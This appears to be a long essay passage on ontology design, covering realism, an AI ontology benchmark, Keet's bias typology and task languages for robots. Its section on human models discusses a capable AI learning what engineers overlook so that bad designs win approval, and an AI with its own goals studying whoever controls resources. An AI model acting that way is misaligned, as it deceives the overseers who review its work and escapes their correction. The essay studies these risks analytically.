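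Suppose the insurer's first question is whether Anna is a patient. The five axioms and the record treats(StMarys, Anna) imply Patient(Anna), so the ontology passes. The next question is whether Dora is a patient. She is on the waiting list, and the facts state that nobody has treated her. Neither Patient(Dora) nor its negation follows. If the offices want an answer, they can add an axiom that makes treatment necessary for being a patient:

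∀x (Patient(x) → ∃y treats(y, x))

It now follows that Dora is not a patient. If no question concerned people on waiting lists, the offices could leave the axiom out. Competency questions make Gruber's advice to claim as little as possible more specific, because a designer can ask which question would go unanswered without each axiom. Two designers with the same questions might find different sets of axioms that answer them, but they could at least check each other's choices.

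The test checks whether an answer follows from the axioms, so an answer can pass and still be false. If the offices include the earlier axiom that every patient is covered by some organization, it follows that some organization covers the tourist who is paying cash, which is wrong. The designers can catch the mistake by writing down the answers they expect for some real cases, including the tourist's, but they need to know about real patients to do so. Designers who follow Gruber therefore need facts about the world to check their answers. Those who follow Smith and Ceusters need something like a list of questions to choose what to record, because a science contains more types than any project has time to include.

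### Experiments with developers

Supporters claim that upper ontologies make systems easier to combine and ontologies quicker to build, while critics complain that upper ontologies are too complicated. Bernabé, Queralt-Rosinach and colleagues (2023), in *The use of foundational ontologies in biomedical research*, reviewed 79 papers that used them and found only one that tested such claims experimentally. Of the 49 papers that described developing an ontology, 16 followed a formal method to build it and only 4 followed one to evaluate it.

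Keet (2011), in *The Use of Foundational Ontologies in Ontology Development*, ran one of the few experiments on whether upper ontologies help newcomers. After a lecture on DOLCE, BFO and part-whole relations, participants built domain ontologies in OWL. About a third chose to start from an upper ontology, and the rest started from scratch. On average, those who used an upper ontology added more new classes and class expressions (descriptions that combine classes and relations) than the others, and significantly fewer relations. Nobody in either group confused being part of something with being a kind of it. Keet concluded that the benefits of using an upper ontology outweighed the time spent learning it, because the resulting ontologies were larger, easier to understand and easier to connect with others.

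Since the participants chose their own group, those who picked an upper ontology may have been more motivated or better prepared. A larger ontology also isn't necessarily a better one. Even taken at face value, the result doesn't favor realism, because the lecture covered both BFO, which takes a realist approach, and DOLCE, which aims to capture the categories behind language and thought.

The realist case also depends on developers who share an upper ontology using its categories in the same way. In *Measuring Expert Performance at Manually Classifying* (2018), eight BFO experts classified 46 familiar things from the travel domain under BFO's classes in a web survey. On average, they agreed with an expert panel's decisions 51% of the time. This is far better than random guessing, but if two teams classify their data this inconsistently, the shared categories will create some of the mismatches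 they were meant to prevent.

Eight people are a small sample, and the panel may sometimes have been wrong. Smith and Ceusters could also reply that travel isn't a science, and that in their method subject experts choose the terms and revise them as users report problems. Still, the participants knew both BFO and travel, so ignorance of either is unlikely to explain their disagreement.

### AutoOntologyBench

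The largest test of whether ontologies help with tasks, *AutoOntologyBench* (Shao, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), uses AI systems as the developers. It contains 19,947 tasks from 18 real sources in seven domains, including chemistry, biology, clinical guidelines and household tasks. Wherever possible, the software that already applies a source's rules also grades the answers. In one task, the source requires every section of a computer cluster to have a label identifying its owner, and the model has to repair two missing or faulty labels. The source's own rule engine then checks the result.

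Nine models attempted the tasks under several conditions. Depending on the condition, they answered directly, retrieved passages from the public evidence, wrote what they had learned in the source's own rule language, built a small ontology, or retrieved passages and organized them into an ontology. For comparison, the models also attempted the tasks with an expert-derived reference containing the correct rules. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over the nine models. "Matching" tasks require the model to connect entries from independent sources.

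| What the model worked with | All tasks | Matching | Chemistry | Policy rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 36.0 | 21.3 | 16.8 | 50.8 |
| Retrieved passages | 38.7 | 24.1 | 18.5 | 54.2 |
| The source's own rule language | 39.0 | 22.7 | 19.9 | 55.4 |
| An ontology it built | 41.9 | 33.2 | 26.0 | 52.1 |
| Retrieved passages and an ontology it built | 44.8 | 35.7 | 30.4 | 53.7 |
| Expert-derived reference | 57.8 | 48.3 | 60.0 | 59.9 |

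Adding an ontology to retrieval raised success by 6.1 points. When Shao and colleagues weighted their 16 task environments equally, the gain fell to 4.1 points, which was still statistically distinguishable from zero. The advantage of an ontology without retrieval over retrieval alone fell from 3.2 to 1.4 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The ontology also raised the number of tokens (the units of text that a model processes) used per success from about 44,000 to about 54,000.

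The source's own rule language performed about as well as retrieval overall, but it was the best format a model could write for itself in policy and web interfaces, where the rules already exist in a form that software can run. In both domains, adding an ontology to retrieval made the results slightly worse. Ontologies helped most in chemistry and biology, where a model may have to work out that entries in a reaction database and a compound database refer to the same substance. The comparison is somewhat uneven because it omits the rule language combined with retrieval, the closest rival to the winning condition.

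These differences fit Bylander and Chandrasekaran's claim that the best representation depends on the problem. Guarino might answer that the ontologies and the rule files also differed in content. An ontology could record which entries in two sources correspond, but the rule files had no such links. Shao and colleagues also tested an empty ontology, which declared only prefixes for names, to separate the effect of an ontology's content from that of its interface. On the 13,847 tasks that weren't repairs, the models solved 21.0% with the empty ontology, 27.2% with nothing extra and 33.7% with an ontology they had built. The gain therefore came from what the ontologies contained, which fits the answer Guarino might give. However, this test doesn't measure how well the same content would work in a rule file.

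The 13.0-point gap between the best agent-built condition and the expert-derived reference mainly measures how much the models failed to find out about the sources' rules, because the researchers derived the correct answers from the reference in every case. It is not a comparison of machine-built and expert-built ontologies, since the reference is an ontology only for the sources that publish their data in RDF, the web's standard data format. For the other sources, it consists of the source's own rules. Even with the reference, the models failed 42% of the tasks.

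In a further experiment on 2,400 tasks, Shao and colleagues gave the models the reference, a copy with a single error, or the copy with the error fixed. On the 1,500 tasks whose solution depended on the affected element, the error reduced the success rate from 79.1% to 55.5%, and fixing it reversed most of the drop. The success rate on the other 900 tasks barely changed. This is good evidence that accurate content matters, beyond the benefit of having some structure.

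"Accurate" here means faithful to the source, so this result doesn't support realism. A model would be marked wrong for correcting a mistake in a database and right for copying it. Shao and colleagues note that running a clinical rule correctly doesn't establish that the treatment works. The gains in chemistry don't favor realism either, because Smith and Ceusters, Merrill, and Gruber would all expect a model that finds matching entries to do better. Smith and Ceusters would say that two entries match because they refer to instances of one type of compound. Merrill could say that the same predicate is true of both samples, and Gruber that the curators of the two databases agreed on how to use their identifiers.

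The benchmark also doesn't test the main benefit that Smith and Ceusters promise, that ontologies built by separate groups will still fit together years later. The models built a new ontology for each task, with a median of three concepts and 11 relations and properties, and didn't reuse it for another task.

A direct test would need two sets of developers who follow the same rules about single inheritance, evidence and reuse. Researchers would tell one set to name the types that exist in their field, and the other to answer a list of competency questions. Within each set, pairs of teams would build ontologies for neighboring fields without contact. Other people would then merge each pair for a use that nobody had mentioned, and the researchers would count the contradictions and wrong answers in the result. If the realist teams did better, that would support Smith and Ceusters' advice about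 how developers should think of their work. It still wouldn't show that universals exist, because by their own account someone who denies that universals exist could follow the same instructions.

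## How classes and relations carry their designers' goals

Whatever developers believe about universals, they can't record everything about a hospital, so they have to decide what to leave out. *What is a Knowledge Representation?* (Davis, Shrobe and Szolovits, 1993) puts that decision at the center of ontological commitment. A program that plans the assembly of a bicycle works with stand-ins for the wheels and chain. Any stand-in other than the bicycle itself leaves something out, so choosing a representation means deciding what to attend to and what to ignore. Davis and colleagues compare these commitments to a strong pair of glasses, which brings part of the world into sharp focus and blurs the rest.

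This is a looser sense of commitment than Gruber's or Guarino's. Davis and colleagues admit in a footnote that the phrase isn't quite right for what they mean, which is a way of viewing the world and not a claim about what exists. Their sense also covers choices that come before any vocabulary. The early medical programs MYCIN and INTERNIST both diagnosed illness, but MYCIN's designers wrote rules that connect symptoms with diseases, while INTERNIST's designers described a classic case of each disease for the program to compare with the patient. They then arranged the diseases by organ, with categories such as liver disease and kidney disease at the top, and still had to choose which conditions to include. Davis and colleagues mention alcoholism, homosexuality and chronic fatigue syndrome as conditions whose status as diseases people in medicine have debated.

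Davis and colleagues regard the blurring as useful, because the world contains far more detail than any reasoner could handle. They think much of the skill lies in finding a representation that keeps errors small for the task at hand. But whatever a designer ignores may matter later, and her idea of what matters depends on what she wants the program to do.

### Six choices that a goal can influence

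A designer's goal can affect which classes and relations an ontology includes, where the boundary of a class falls, how finely its subclasses divide it, what the terms are called, and which classes are disjoint or exhaustive. Most of the examples below come from Keet's *Bias in ontologies* (2021).

GoodRelations, a vocabulary for online shops, shows how the choice of classes limits what an ontology can describe. Its developers, who worked in Europe, included cash as the only way to pay on delivery, although customers in places where robberies are common often pay the courier with a prepaid card or a QR code. They also assumed that every business is legally registered, so GoodRelations cannot accurately describe the traders who sell through their phones in the large informal economies of many countries.

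Moving a diagnostic boundary can change how many people are counted as having a disorder, even if the people do not change. Between the fourth and fifth editions of its diagnostic manual, the DSM, the American Psychiatric Association lowered the number of criteria required to diagnose an alcohol disorder. It also lengthened the list of criteria, partly by replacing one class with four new ones that were arguably features of it. Researchers who applied both editions to the same data found more cases with the newer one. Keet also describes a model that determined which women qualified for hormone therapy at menopause. According to her, people with economic incentives narrowed the range of hormone levels that counted as normal so that more women would qualify, and cancer incidence rose as an unintended result. Keet cites no source for this history, so the alcohol case is better evidence, although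 in that case commentators blamed a mixture of culture and scientific disagreement, not money.

How finely subclasses divide a class can affect who gets paid. Bowker and Star (1999), in *Sorting Things Out*, report a study of one health insurer's coding system. Doctors wanted the finest categories so that they could earn the most by claiming for each procedure separately. Data-entry staff and hospital administrators wanted fewer, broader categories, which were quicker to use. If St Mary's adopted the doctors' scheme, Anna's vaccination might be recorded as a consultation, an injection and a period of observation, each with its own fee.

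Coarse categories can also hide distinctions. The Dirty War Index, a tool meant to inform public health work in armed conflicts, counted former soldiers as civilians, although the database it drew on had recorded them separately. Keet argues that the merger made one side of a conflict look better. Users can combine separate counts themselves but can't recover them from a total.

Relations are harder to notice, because two designs can describe the same event. Keet compares three ways to represent a COVID-19 patient on a ventilator. A designer who wants detail and reuse makes ventilation a kind of treatment and relates the patient to it by participation. A designer who wants fast data processing gives each patient an attribute that is either true or false:

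Patient ⊑ ∃isOnVentilator.Boolean

The first design lets the hospital record and date two separate periods of ventilation, while the second records only whether the patient is on a ventilator. Someone who indexes journal articles needs neither, and would rather have a list of synonyms such as "ventilator support" and "mechanical ventilation." The same difference appears in published ontologies. CODO, which Indian developers built for recording COVID-19 cases, has 45 attributes of this kind, while the Coronavirus Infectious Disease Ontology (CIDO) has none in the version that Keet studied.

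The names of terms make no difference to a reasoner, but they affect what people file under each class. Keet found the classes "terrorist" and "terroristgroup" in one ontology of terrorism, while an ontology of cyberterrorism has a neutral class of actors that includes protestors. A clerk who files the same person in both ontologies will probably record different things about them. Keet notes that the less the axioms constrain a class, the more its users rely on its name.

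### Disjoint and exhaustive classes

Some axioms declare that a list of subclasses is complete. CODO's developers wrote one about gender:

GenderType ≡ {Female, Male}

Here ≡ means that the two sides have the same members. If a clinic adds NonBinary as a third gender type, an OWL reasoner infers, as with the two insurers in Anna's record, that NonBinary is another name for Female or Male, but not which one. It reports a contradiction only if somebody has also declared all three distinct.

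Keet works through a similar problem in Genet, an ontology of moral theories that she wrote with a colleague. Its purpose includes letting a robot's owner adjust the robot's behavior to the owner's moral views. The class PatientKind contains whatever can have moral value, and has nothing to do with hospitals. In outline, Genet's authors divided it into four classes that don't overlap, where ⊔ means "or":

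PatientKind ≡ Human ⊔ NonHumanAnimal ⊔ Nature ⊔ OtherSentient

Suppose an owner believes that robots have moral value too and adds a class Robot.

| What the owner adds | What the reasoner infers |
|---|---|
| Robot ⊑ PatientKind | Every robot belongs to one of the four classes. |
| Robot is disjoint from Human, NonHumanAnimal and Nature. | Robot ⊑ OtherSentient, so every robot is sentient. |
| Robot is disjoint from OtherSentient, because the owner doesn't believe that inanimate objects can be sentient. | Robot ⊑ ⊥, so nothing can be a robot. |

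If the owner now enters an actual robot, the whole ontology becomes inconsistent. The remaining option is to change Genet's own axioms, which makes the owner's copy incompatible with everyone else's.

Genet includes an axiom that defines its list of four kinds as complete. The axiom lets a reasoner classify things by elimination, but it also turns a list of the cases its designers had thought of into a claim that there are no others. As a result, adding Robot has implications for whether robots are sentient, even if the designers had no opinion about robots. Without the axiom, Robot could have become a fifth kind with no such implications. Keet considers the list itself a bias, because someone who thinks that only humans have moral value would reject three of its four entries.

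Keet expects developers to find most of these problems before publishing, since they usually run a reasoner over the ontology to check for errors. A reasoner would catch the empty class but not the sentient robot, because that conclusion is logically consistent, so a person would have to read it and object.

### Keet's eight kinds of bias

Keet sorts biases by their source rather than by the part of the ontology they affect, and marks whether developers introduce each kind knowingly. Most of the examples in the table are hers.

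| Kind | Deliberate? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophical | Yes | A developer who builds on DOLCE accepts abstract entities, and one who builds on BFO doesn't. |
| Purpose | Yes | A yes-or-no attribute for ventilation suits a fast database. |
| Science | Yes | Capitalist and socialist economists would write different ontologies of the economy. |
| Granularity | Either | If "government building" has no subclasses, a bombed state hospital and a bombed military base look alike. |
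| Linguistic | Either | English speakers may include only "river," where French distinguishes a *fleuve*, which reaches the sea, from a *rivière*, which joins another river. |
| Socio-cultural | Either | A company that insures employees' spouses has to decide how many spouses an employee may have. |
| Political or religious | Either | Religious views probably influenced the DSM's former listing of homosexuality as a disorder. |
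| Economic | Yes | An expert panel of the Obesity Society gave access to resources as the main reason to call obesity a disease. |

Keet calls the deliberate kinds of bias "explicit," which could mislead because a deliberate bias is not always stated openly. She notes that insiders know some of these biases very well while newcomers have to be told. Someone who sets a threshold to sell more medicine does so deliberately but has little reason to announce it. A hospital that adopts the ontology years later has the same difficulty with an undocumented deliberate bias as with an accidental one.

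She recommends development teams with several languages and backgrounds to catch the accidental kinds. This seems sensible for the linguistic and socio-cultural ones, but it would do less about economic motives, which team members can share whatever languages they speak.

### An audit of three COVID-19 ontologies

To see how common these biases are, Keet examined three ontologies of the same subject that separate groups had released in July and August 2020. She chose a single subject because groups working on it at the same time must have had some reason not to collaborate, and that reason might be bias. The release dates also made it less likely that the groups had copied from one another.

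CIDO's developers wanted to integrate data about the virus, its hosts, drugs and vaccines, and they followed BFO's principles. Keet assessed CIDO's smaller base file, which has 82 classes. CODO has 51 classes and is for publishing data about cases and patients. COVoc, from the European Bioinformatics Institute, has 541 classes and helps curators sort the scientific literature.

| Kind of bias | CIDO | CODO | COVoc |
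|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophical | Present | Absent | Present |
| Purpose | Absent | Present | Present |
| Science | Absent | Absent | Present |
| Granularity | Partly | Present | Present |
| Linguistic | Present | Absent | Absent |
| Socio-cultural | Present | Present | Present |
| Political or religious | Present | Present | Present |
| Economic | Absent | Absent | Absent |

Keet found several signs of an American point of view in CIDO. The ontology includes "Wuhan virus" as a name for the virus, and its only two classes of testing organization are drive-through sites and organizations with emergency authorization from the US Food and Drug Administration. Staff at Dublin Airport's walk-through testing center would have had to file it under one of the two. One clerk might choose drive-through because people pass through the center, and another might choose the American authorization because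 the center was official. A later search for either class would then miss some centers and wrongly include others.

The only infected family member that CODO represents is a spouse. Keet attributes this to the idea of a family as two parents and their children. She suggests recording households instead, since a patient may live with grandparents, cousins or domestic workers, and a migrant worker's spouse may live somewhere else. CODO's category "mild and very mild" came from the Indian government, according to a note by its developers.

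COVoc has classes for two continents and ten countries, including Hong Kong, Taiwan and, by mistake, West Africa. It classifies viruses as organisms, which Keet says no current definition of an organism supports. Its only class for biological sex is male, so curators had no term for tagging papers on women and COVID-19, which researchers had been publishing since at least March 2020.

The audit is small, and Keet calls it preliminary in her title. It covers three ontologies as they stood in the summer of 2020, and she warned that their developers might fix some of the faults before her paper appeared. She was the only assessor, and her table gives a misplaced continent the same weight as the omission of sex. COVoc also has more than six times as many classes as the CIDO file, so it has more places where a fault could occur.

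Some of the judgments could easily have been different. Keet objects to CIDO's "presumptive positive" diagnosis. She takes it to cover people still waiting for a result and estimates that it is wrong 45 to 95% of the time. But in early 2020, American health officials used the phrase for samples that had tested positive in a state or local laboratory and were awaiting federal confirmation. If CIDO's developers meant this, most of the people given that label probably did have the virus, and "pending result," one of Keet's suggested replacements, would have been less accurate. Her reading still shows how a user outside the United States might understand the term.

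Keet presented the work again at a workshop in September 2021, as *An exploration into cognitive bias in ontologies*, with the same eight kinds and the same three ontologies, so this was not an independent check. A study by Geller and Kollapally from the same year, described in the survey *The Lifecycle of "Facts"* (2022), comes closer to one. They found that gaps in medical ontologies led to under-reporting of incidents involving race, and they proposed remedies based on an analysis of real incidents and on terms from outside sources. Both studies conclude that missing classes do harm, although they looked for different things. *Leveraging Ontologies to Document Bias in Data* (2024) instead offers an ontology for recording biases in data and machine learning, along with the harms they may cause. Designing it would also require all six kinds of choice, beginning with what counts as a bias.

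Using a program to derive an ontology from data does not avoid bias either. *Knowledge Graphs and Machine Learning in biased C4I applications* (2021), a position paper, argues that engineers who design ontologies from the top down, often with an application in mind, pass on their own biases, and that programs that extract axioms from data pass on the biases of the data.

### How a trial registry becomes a list of treatments

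Keet's most detailed example of harm begins with two of CIDO's axioms. One makes every experimental drug in a clinical trial a COVID-19 drug. The other makes every COVID-19 drug a treatment for some COVID-19 disease process. In shortened form:

ExperimentalDrug ⊑ COVID19Drug

COVID19Drug ⊑ ∃treatmentFor.COVID19Process

Suppose a health agency connects CIDO to its databases. Engineers link each class to a database query that finds its members, and users ask questions through the ontology without knowing how the tables are organized.

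1. The engineers link ExperimentalDrug to the American registry of clinical trials.
2. The registry contains trials of hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19. Keet counted 47 in January 2021, of which 24 were active.
3. Hydroxychloroquine is therefore an ExperimentalDrug.
4. By the first axiom, it is also a COVID19Drug.
5. By the second, it is a treatment for some COVID-19 disease process.
6. A doctor asks for all COVID-19 drugs. The system collects the members of COVID19Drug and of each of its subclasses, and hydroxychloroquine is in the answer.

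The registry is accurate, the query is correct, and each inference is valid. But according to Keet, hydroxychloroquine didn't treat COVID-19 effectively and no country had approved it for that purpose. She calls CIDO's first axiom wishful thinking. She presents the example as a scenario and doesn't report that any working system gave this answer, though CIDO, the registry and the method of linking them all existed.

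Whether the axioms are false depends partly on what "treatment for" means. The second axiom is true of every substance in a trial if the phrase means that doctors give the substance to treat the disease, but it is false of many of them if the phrase means that the substance works. Someone looking for every substance that researchers had tried would want hydroxychloroquine in the answer, and CIDO's hierarchy would suit them well. The doctor uses the same words to ask which substances work.

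A small change would serve both the researcher and the doctor. The developers could add a class for substances that anyone has given for COVID-19, with approved drugs and experimental drugs as separate subclasses, and apply the second axiom only to the approved drugs. The researcher would query the whole class, and the doctor would query only the approved drugs.

CIDO's developers made this mistake even though they followed the realist method. The method has developers check whether a term has instances, and "experimental drug in clinical trial" plainly has many. Their mistake was where they put the class in the hierarchy. Keet counts this as a socio-cultural bias and marks CIDO as free of scientific bias, although whether a substance is an effective drug seems as scientific a question as any in the audit.

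### The International Classification of Diseases

The International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which countries use to code causes of death and illness, shows what happens to such choices over a century. It isn't a full ontology because it has no axioms, but its compilers had to make most of the same decisions as ontology designers.

According to *The History of Information Infrastructures* (Bowker, 1996), in 1891 the International Statistical Institute asked a committee under Jacques Bertillon, chief of statistics for the city of Paris, to prepare a list of causes of death. Bertillon based it on the list his own office used. The Institute adopted it in 1893, and some governments began using it at once. Doctors in South Africa soon remarked that it under-represented tropical diseases, which a Paris office seldom needed to record.

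The imbalance lasted into ICD-9-CM, a later American version, which has separate codes for falls from playground equipment, chairs, wheelchairs, beds and commodes, while its index divides snakes only into venomous and nonvenomous. A hospital in the rural tropics would have more use for the names of particular snakes.

The original International Classification of Diseases listed about 200 diseases because, according to Bowker and Star, that was the most that would fit on the large census sheets then in use. This limit is encoding bias in Gruber's sense, and it restricted which illnesses a country could count.

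Later committees had a reason to leave old choices alone, because redefining a disease would prevent anyone from comparing deaths from it before and after the change. According to the preface to the fifth revision, in 1938, the conference gave up many possible improvements to keep the statistics comparable and spare clerks a change of habits. So a choice that suited one office's work in the 1890s became hard to reverse once other people's statistics depended on it. Bowker adds that the World Health Organization, which took over the list after the Second World War, destroyed the records of the negotiations behind each edition, so users can see which categories survived but seldom why.

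The list also has too many kinds of users to suit them all. Insurers want it to set payments and premiums, epidemiologists to trace new diseases, and governments to decide where to open clinics. For legal reasons, ICD-9-CM separates legally from illegally induced abortions, but it lists the same nine possible complications for both. Bowker quotes a specialist in accident statistics who compares a chisel, a hand drill and a spanner. One researcher classifies them by shape, because the chisel is edged, the drill pointed and the spanner neither, while another classifies them by motion, because people push the chisel, turn the spanner and rotate the drill. Both groupings are valid, and each would suit a different plan for preventing injuries.

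The people who fill in the forms have goals too. Bowker and Star describe an academic who discussed with her psychoanalyst each year which diagnosis to put on her insurance claim. It had to be serious enough for the insurer to pay but harmless enough not to hurt her if it leaked. She and the analyst chose obsessive-compulsive, which she thought no academic would ever be penalized for. An insurer who analyzed such claims would learn less about patients' conditions than about which diagnoses they were willing to report.

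Bowker and Star also think that using a classification can make it look correct. In their hypothetical example, doctors record only the physical signs of schizophrenia and offer only physical treatments. All the evidence is then physical, and the disease seems to be purely a chemical imbalance. They add that such a cycle is never complete, because the people and things involved are so varied. The possibility still matters for an audit like Keet's, since data coded with a vocabulary are poor evidence of what the vocabulary leaves out.

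### Is a choice that fits its purpose a bias?

An engineer could object that much of this is ordinary design, since a vocabulary for sorting journal articles shouldn't resemble one for recording patients. Keet partly agrees. She lists purpose among her eight kinds of bias but doubts that it belongs there, because such choices concern engineering more than knowledge. Davis and colleagues' account also supports the objection, because if every representation ignores something, ignoring something can't be a fault in itself. Ferrario (2025) observes that people now use the word "bias" everywhere from casual conversation to scientific research, and that the real challenge is to bring some order to the cases. If the word applied equally to CODO's attributes and to COVoc's omission of women, it would do little to help anyone decide what to repair.

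The objection holds for some of Keet's findings. COVoc mixes classes with instances and has many unconnected terms at its top level. An ontologist would object to this, but it does little harm to a curator looking for articles. CODO's 45 attributes suit people who enter patient data.

Some omissions are defects by the developers' own standard. COVoc was meant for finding literature, but a curator can't use it to mark studies of women. CODO was meant for recording how people fell ill, but it can't record that a patient caught the virus from her grandmother. Competency questions would have exposed both defects if the developers had thought to ask about women or grandmothers.

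The objection also takes the purpose for granted. If Keet's account of hormone therapy is right, the narrowed thresholds did what the people who wanted more customers hoped, so they succeeded as engineering, but the women who took the medicine had a different purpose. The doctors and the clerks at the health insurer also each wanted categories that were well designed for their own work. Fitness for purpose can't settle a dispute between people whose purposes conflict. Bowker and Star think that every category inescapably favors some point of view over another, and that this is still an ethical choice, "not bad, but dangerous."

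Even a choice that everyone affected would accept can cause errors once other people reuse the ontology for something else, as the interaction problem suggests. Keet remarks that application-independent ontologies are supposed to solve the problem of combining data, and that one tailored to a single application may become part of that problem. She plans to develop a systematic way to note deliberate choices inside the ontology, because a published paper can become separated from it. CODO's developers included such a note for the Indian government's category, so hospital staff in another country who read it will know that they can replace the category. But reasoners ignore annotations, so the doctor who asks for all COVID-19 drugs would still find hydroxychloroquine on her list, and she would see the explanation only if someone had programmed the system to display it.

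## Task languages for AI that is not supposed to model people

Keet wants designers to record their purposes in an ontology so that its users can see them. Designers of restricted AI have nearly the opposite worry. Their ontology's user is an AI system meant to work on pumps or proteins without learning about people, but people choose the words that describe its tasks. If those words reveal what people want, the restriction may fail before the system does anything. How much this matters depends on the reason for the restriction.

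### Reasons to leave human models out

A human model is a representation inside an AI system that lets it predict what people think, want or do. Much research on making powerful AI safe relies on such models, because people find it hard to write down their values, and a system can instead learn them from what people say, choose or approve of. *Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) called for more work on systems that don't use human models.

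The main example is a very capable system that designs a transit network for a new city. Engineers try it on invented cities, and its designs look sensible. If the system knows about trains and streets but nothing about engineers, it can't tailor its designs to what they overlook, so a design that looks good probably is good. If it has learned what engineers approve of, it may have found ways to win their approval other than designing a good network.

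Suppose that half of a system's designs are good, and that the engineers approve 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. Then 90% of the approved designs are good. But if the system learns what the engineers overlook, so that they also approve 90% of its bad designs, only half of the approved designs are good, the same share the city would get without any review.

Leaving out human models doesn't completely remove this problem. Engineers who reject every odd-looking design and adjust the system until its designs look right are also selecting for designs that fool them. Kumar and Garrabrant think this selection pressure is weaker because it applies only when engineers revise the system, whereas a system with a human model can optimize for approval all the time.

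They also expect programming errors to do less harm in a system that knows little about people. A misplaced minus sign could turn a puzzle-solving program into one that avoids solving puzzles, but the same error in a program that pursues people's preferences could make it work against those preferences. A system that predicts people well is also close to being able to manipulate them. And if a system pursues people's values, outsiders can control it by threatening those values. More speculatively, a detailed simulation of a person might itself be able to suffer, and a system that predicts goal-directed people might develop goal-directed parts of its own, though they think modeling people makes this only slightly more likely.

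Their essay leaves out what may be the best reason, which is that inspectors would have some chance of checking whether a system obeys a ban on all reasoning about people. If engineers can partly read what a system is computing, they might learn to tell reasoning about physics from reasoning about people. It would be much harder to tell whether a system that reasons about people all day is trying to help them or to deceive them. One design for restricted AI, called STEM AI, depends on this kind of inspection. Its developers would train a system only on problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and inspect it to confirm that it isn't thinking about anything else.

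### Objections to the restriction

Kumar and Garrabrant list several difficulties themselves. Someone has to turn what people want into a task that doesn't mention people, and explicit specifications usually omit something that people care about. Modelling people may also be the best way to perform well on many tasks. Even a very good theorem prover or a machine that builds things atom by atom would not obviously lead to a better future, because its owners would still have to use it well.

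The restriction also conflicts with close supervision. Grading only a system's physics answers reveals little about the graders, but grading each step of its reasoning, as many safety researchers would like, reveals a good deal about how they think. The system also may not stay ignorant of people. If it had its own goals and became far more capable than people, it would have a reason to study whoever controls the resources it could use. This objection is weaker for a system only somewhat better than people at engineering.

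Narrow systems can do useful work without modeling people. AlphaFold predicts protein shapes, and AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself. But neither is a general scientist, and nobody knows whether developers could train one without large amounts of human writing.

The difficulty most relevant to ontologies is what Kumar and Garrabrant call implicit human models. They write that even tasks that seem to have nothing to do with people "leak at least a little information about their origins in human motivations." The transit network is for passengers, so its designers can hardly state the task without mentioning them. Abstract puzzles also leak such information, though less of it, because someone composed them.

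### Putting a jar in a cabinet

A task language is the formal vocabulary and grammar in which people tell a system what to achieve. The best known is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which dates from 1998. As *Introduction to AI Planning* (2024) explains, a simple PDDL domain consists of predicates and actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before a system can carry it out, and effects, which add facts to the current state or delete them. An action for a household robot might look like this.

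```
(:action put-in
  :parameters (?r ?j ?c)
  :precondition (and (holding ?r ?j) (open ?c))
  :effect (and (inside ?j ?c)
               (not (holding ?r ?j))))
```

If robot r is holding object j and container c is open, then after the action, j is inside c and r no longer holds it. A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of such actions that makes the goal true.

*BEHAVIOR* (2021), a set of 100 household activities for testing robots in simulation, introduced BDDL, a language related to PDDL. BDDL uses PDDL's notation for states but has no actions. An activity consists of a condition that holds at the start and one that must hold at the end, and a physics simulator determines the effects of the robot's movements. In this notation, the task of putting a dirty jar away might be written as follows.

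```
(:init (ontop jar.n.01_1 table.n.02_1)
       (stained jar.n.01_1))
(:goal (and (inside jar.n.01_1 cabinet.n.01_1)
            (not (stained jar.n.01_1))
            (not (open cabinet.n.01_1))))
```

The names come from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. In table.n.02, "n" stands for noun and "02" for the word's second meaning, the piece of furniture (the first is a table of data). The final number identifies a particular table. The goal is for the jar to be clean and inside the cabinet, with the cabinet shut.

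Most of the terms in this task exist because of what people do with jars and cabinets, even though the task includes no people and no predicates about what anyone wants.

| Term | What the software checks | What its makers took from human use |
|---|---|---|
| inside, ontop | How two objects lie relative to each other | Hardly anything, except how far a jar may stick out |
| open | How far a door or drawer has moved | How wide a gap is any use to someone reaching in |
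| stained | Whether marks of a certain kind are on a surface | Which substances people want off a jar (jam counts, but the printed label doesn't) |
| cooked | Whether the food has reached its cooking temperature | How people like their food, and what makes them ill |
| jar, cabinet | The category of the object | That people keep food and store things |

Ants might find the concept "inside" useful, but they would have no reason to distinguish jam from ink. A chemist could describe both substances on the jar without using the word "stained," and the description would omit only that somebody wants one of them removed.

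The grammar also reflects human purposes. *BEHAVIOR* adds a quantifier for pairing objects, which would suit a task like putting one fork beside each plate. The designers chose the activities from the American Time Use Survey, which lists more than 2,200 ways Americans spend their days. They left out activities that involve interacting with people or animals, yet the 100 they kept include packing picnics, assembling gift baskets and putting away toys.

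Its successor, *BEHAVIOR-1K* (2024), has 1,000 activities "grounded in human needs", and again none requires interacting with people. Both benchmarks leave out such interaction because people are very hard to simulate realistically, and *BEHAVIOR-1K* planned to add simulated people once the technology allowed. So the best-developed task languages for household robots omit people, though nobody was trying to hide human purposes from the robots.

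### Robot ontologies and an ontology of minds

Ontologies for robots differ in how much they let a user express about people. The IEEE's 2015 robotics ontology extends SUMO, which has a term for wanting, so an engineer who loads both can record that a kitchen's owner wants a jar put away.

*An Ontology for Unified Modeling of Tasks, Actions, Environments, and Capabilities* (Martorana, Tiddi and colleagues, 2025) presents OntoBOT, an ontology for robots that help people at home, especially older people and others who need assistance. OntoBOT reuses terms from DOLCE and several robot ontologies and adds only three classes and seven relations. Its central notion is the affordance, a possibility for action that depends on both an object and the robot. A drawer affords opening only to a robot that can open drawers. The test case is a kitchen in which a robot prepares breakfast and later tidies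 up. Of the four robots in the paper, only TIAGo is listed as able both to open drawers and to pour, so only TIAGo can get the spoon out and serve the juice.

This treatment of affordances makes the vocabulary somewhat less human. "Graspable" means graspable by this gripper, whether or not a human hand could grasp the object. The people the robots help appear mainly as the source of the user queries that start an activity. Breakfast is still a human concept, however, because a robot's abilities don't explain why cereal and orange juice belong in one activity.

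*Ontology-Driven Robotic Specification Synthesis* (Figat, Mackey and Ingham, 2026) leaves people out of its core concepts. Its method turns a general objective into a detailed specification for a team of robots, and then into software. It uses concepts such as entity, objective, state, resource, capability and affordance, some inspired by two later IEEE robotics standards. In the paper's example, a hypothetical team of robots finds objects and stacks them into a tower. The human purpose appears only in the objective a designer writes at the start. When two robots carry something together, each treats the other as offering an affordance, and would presumably treat a person holding the other end the same way.

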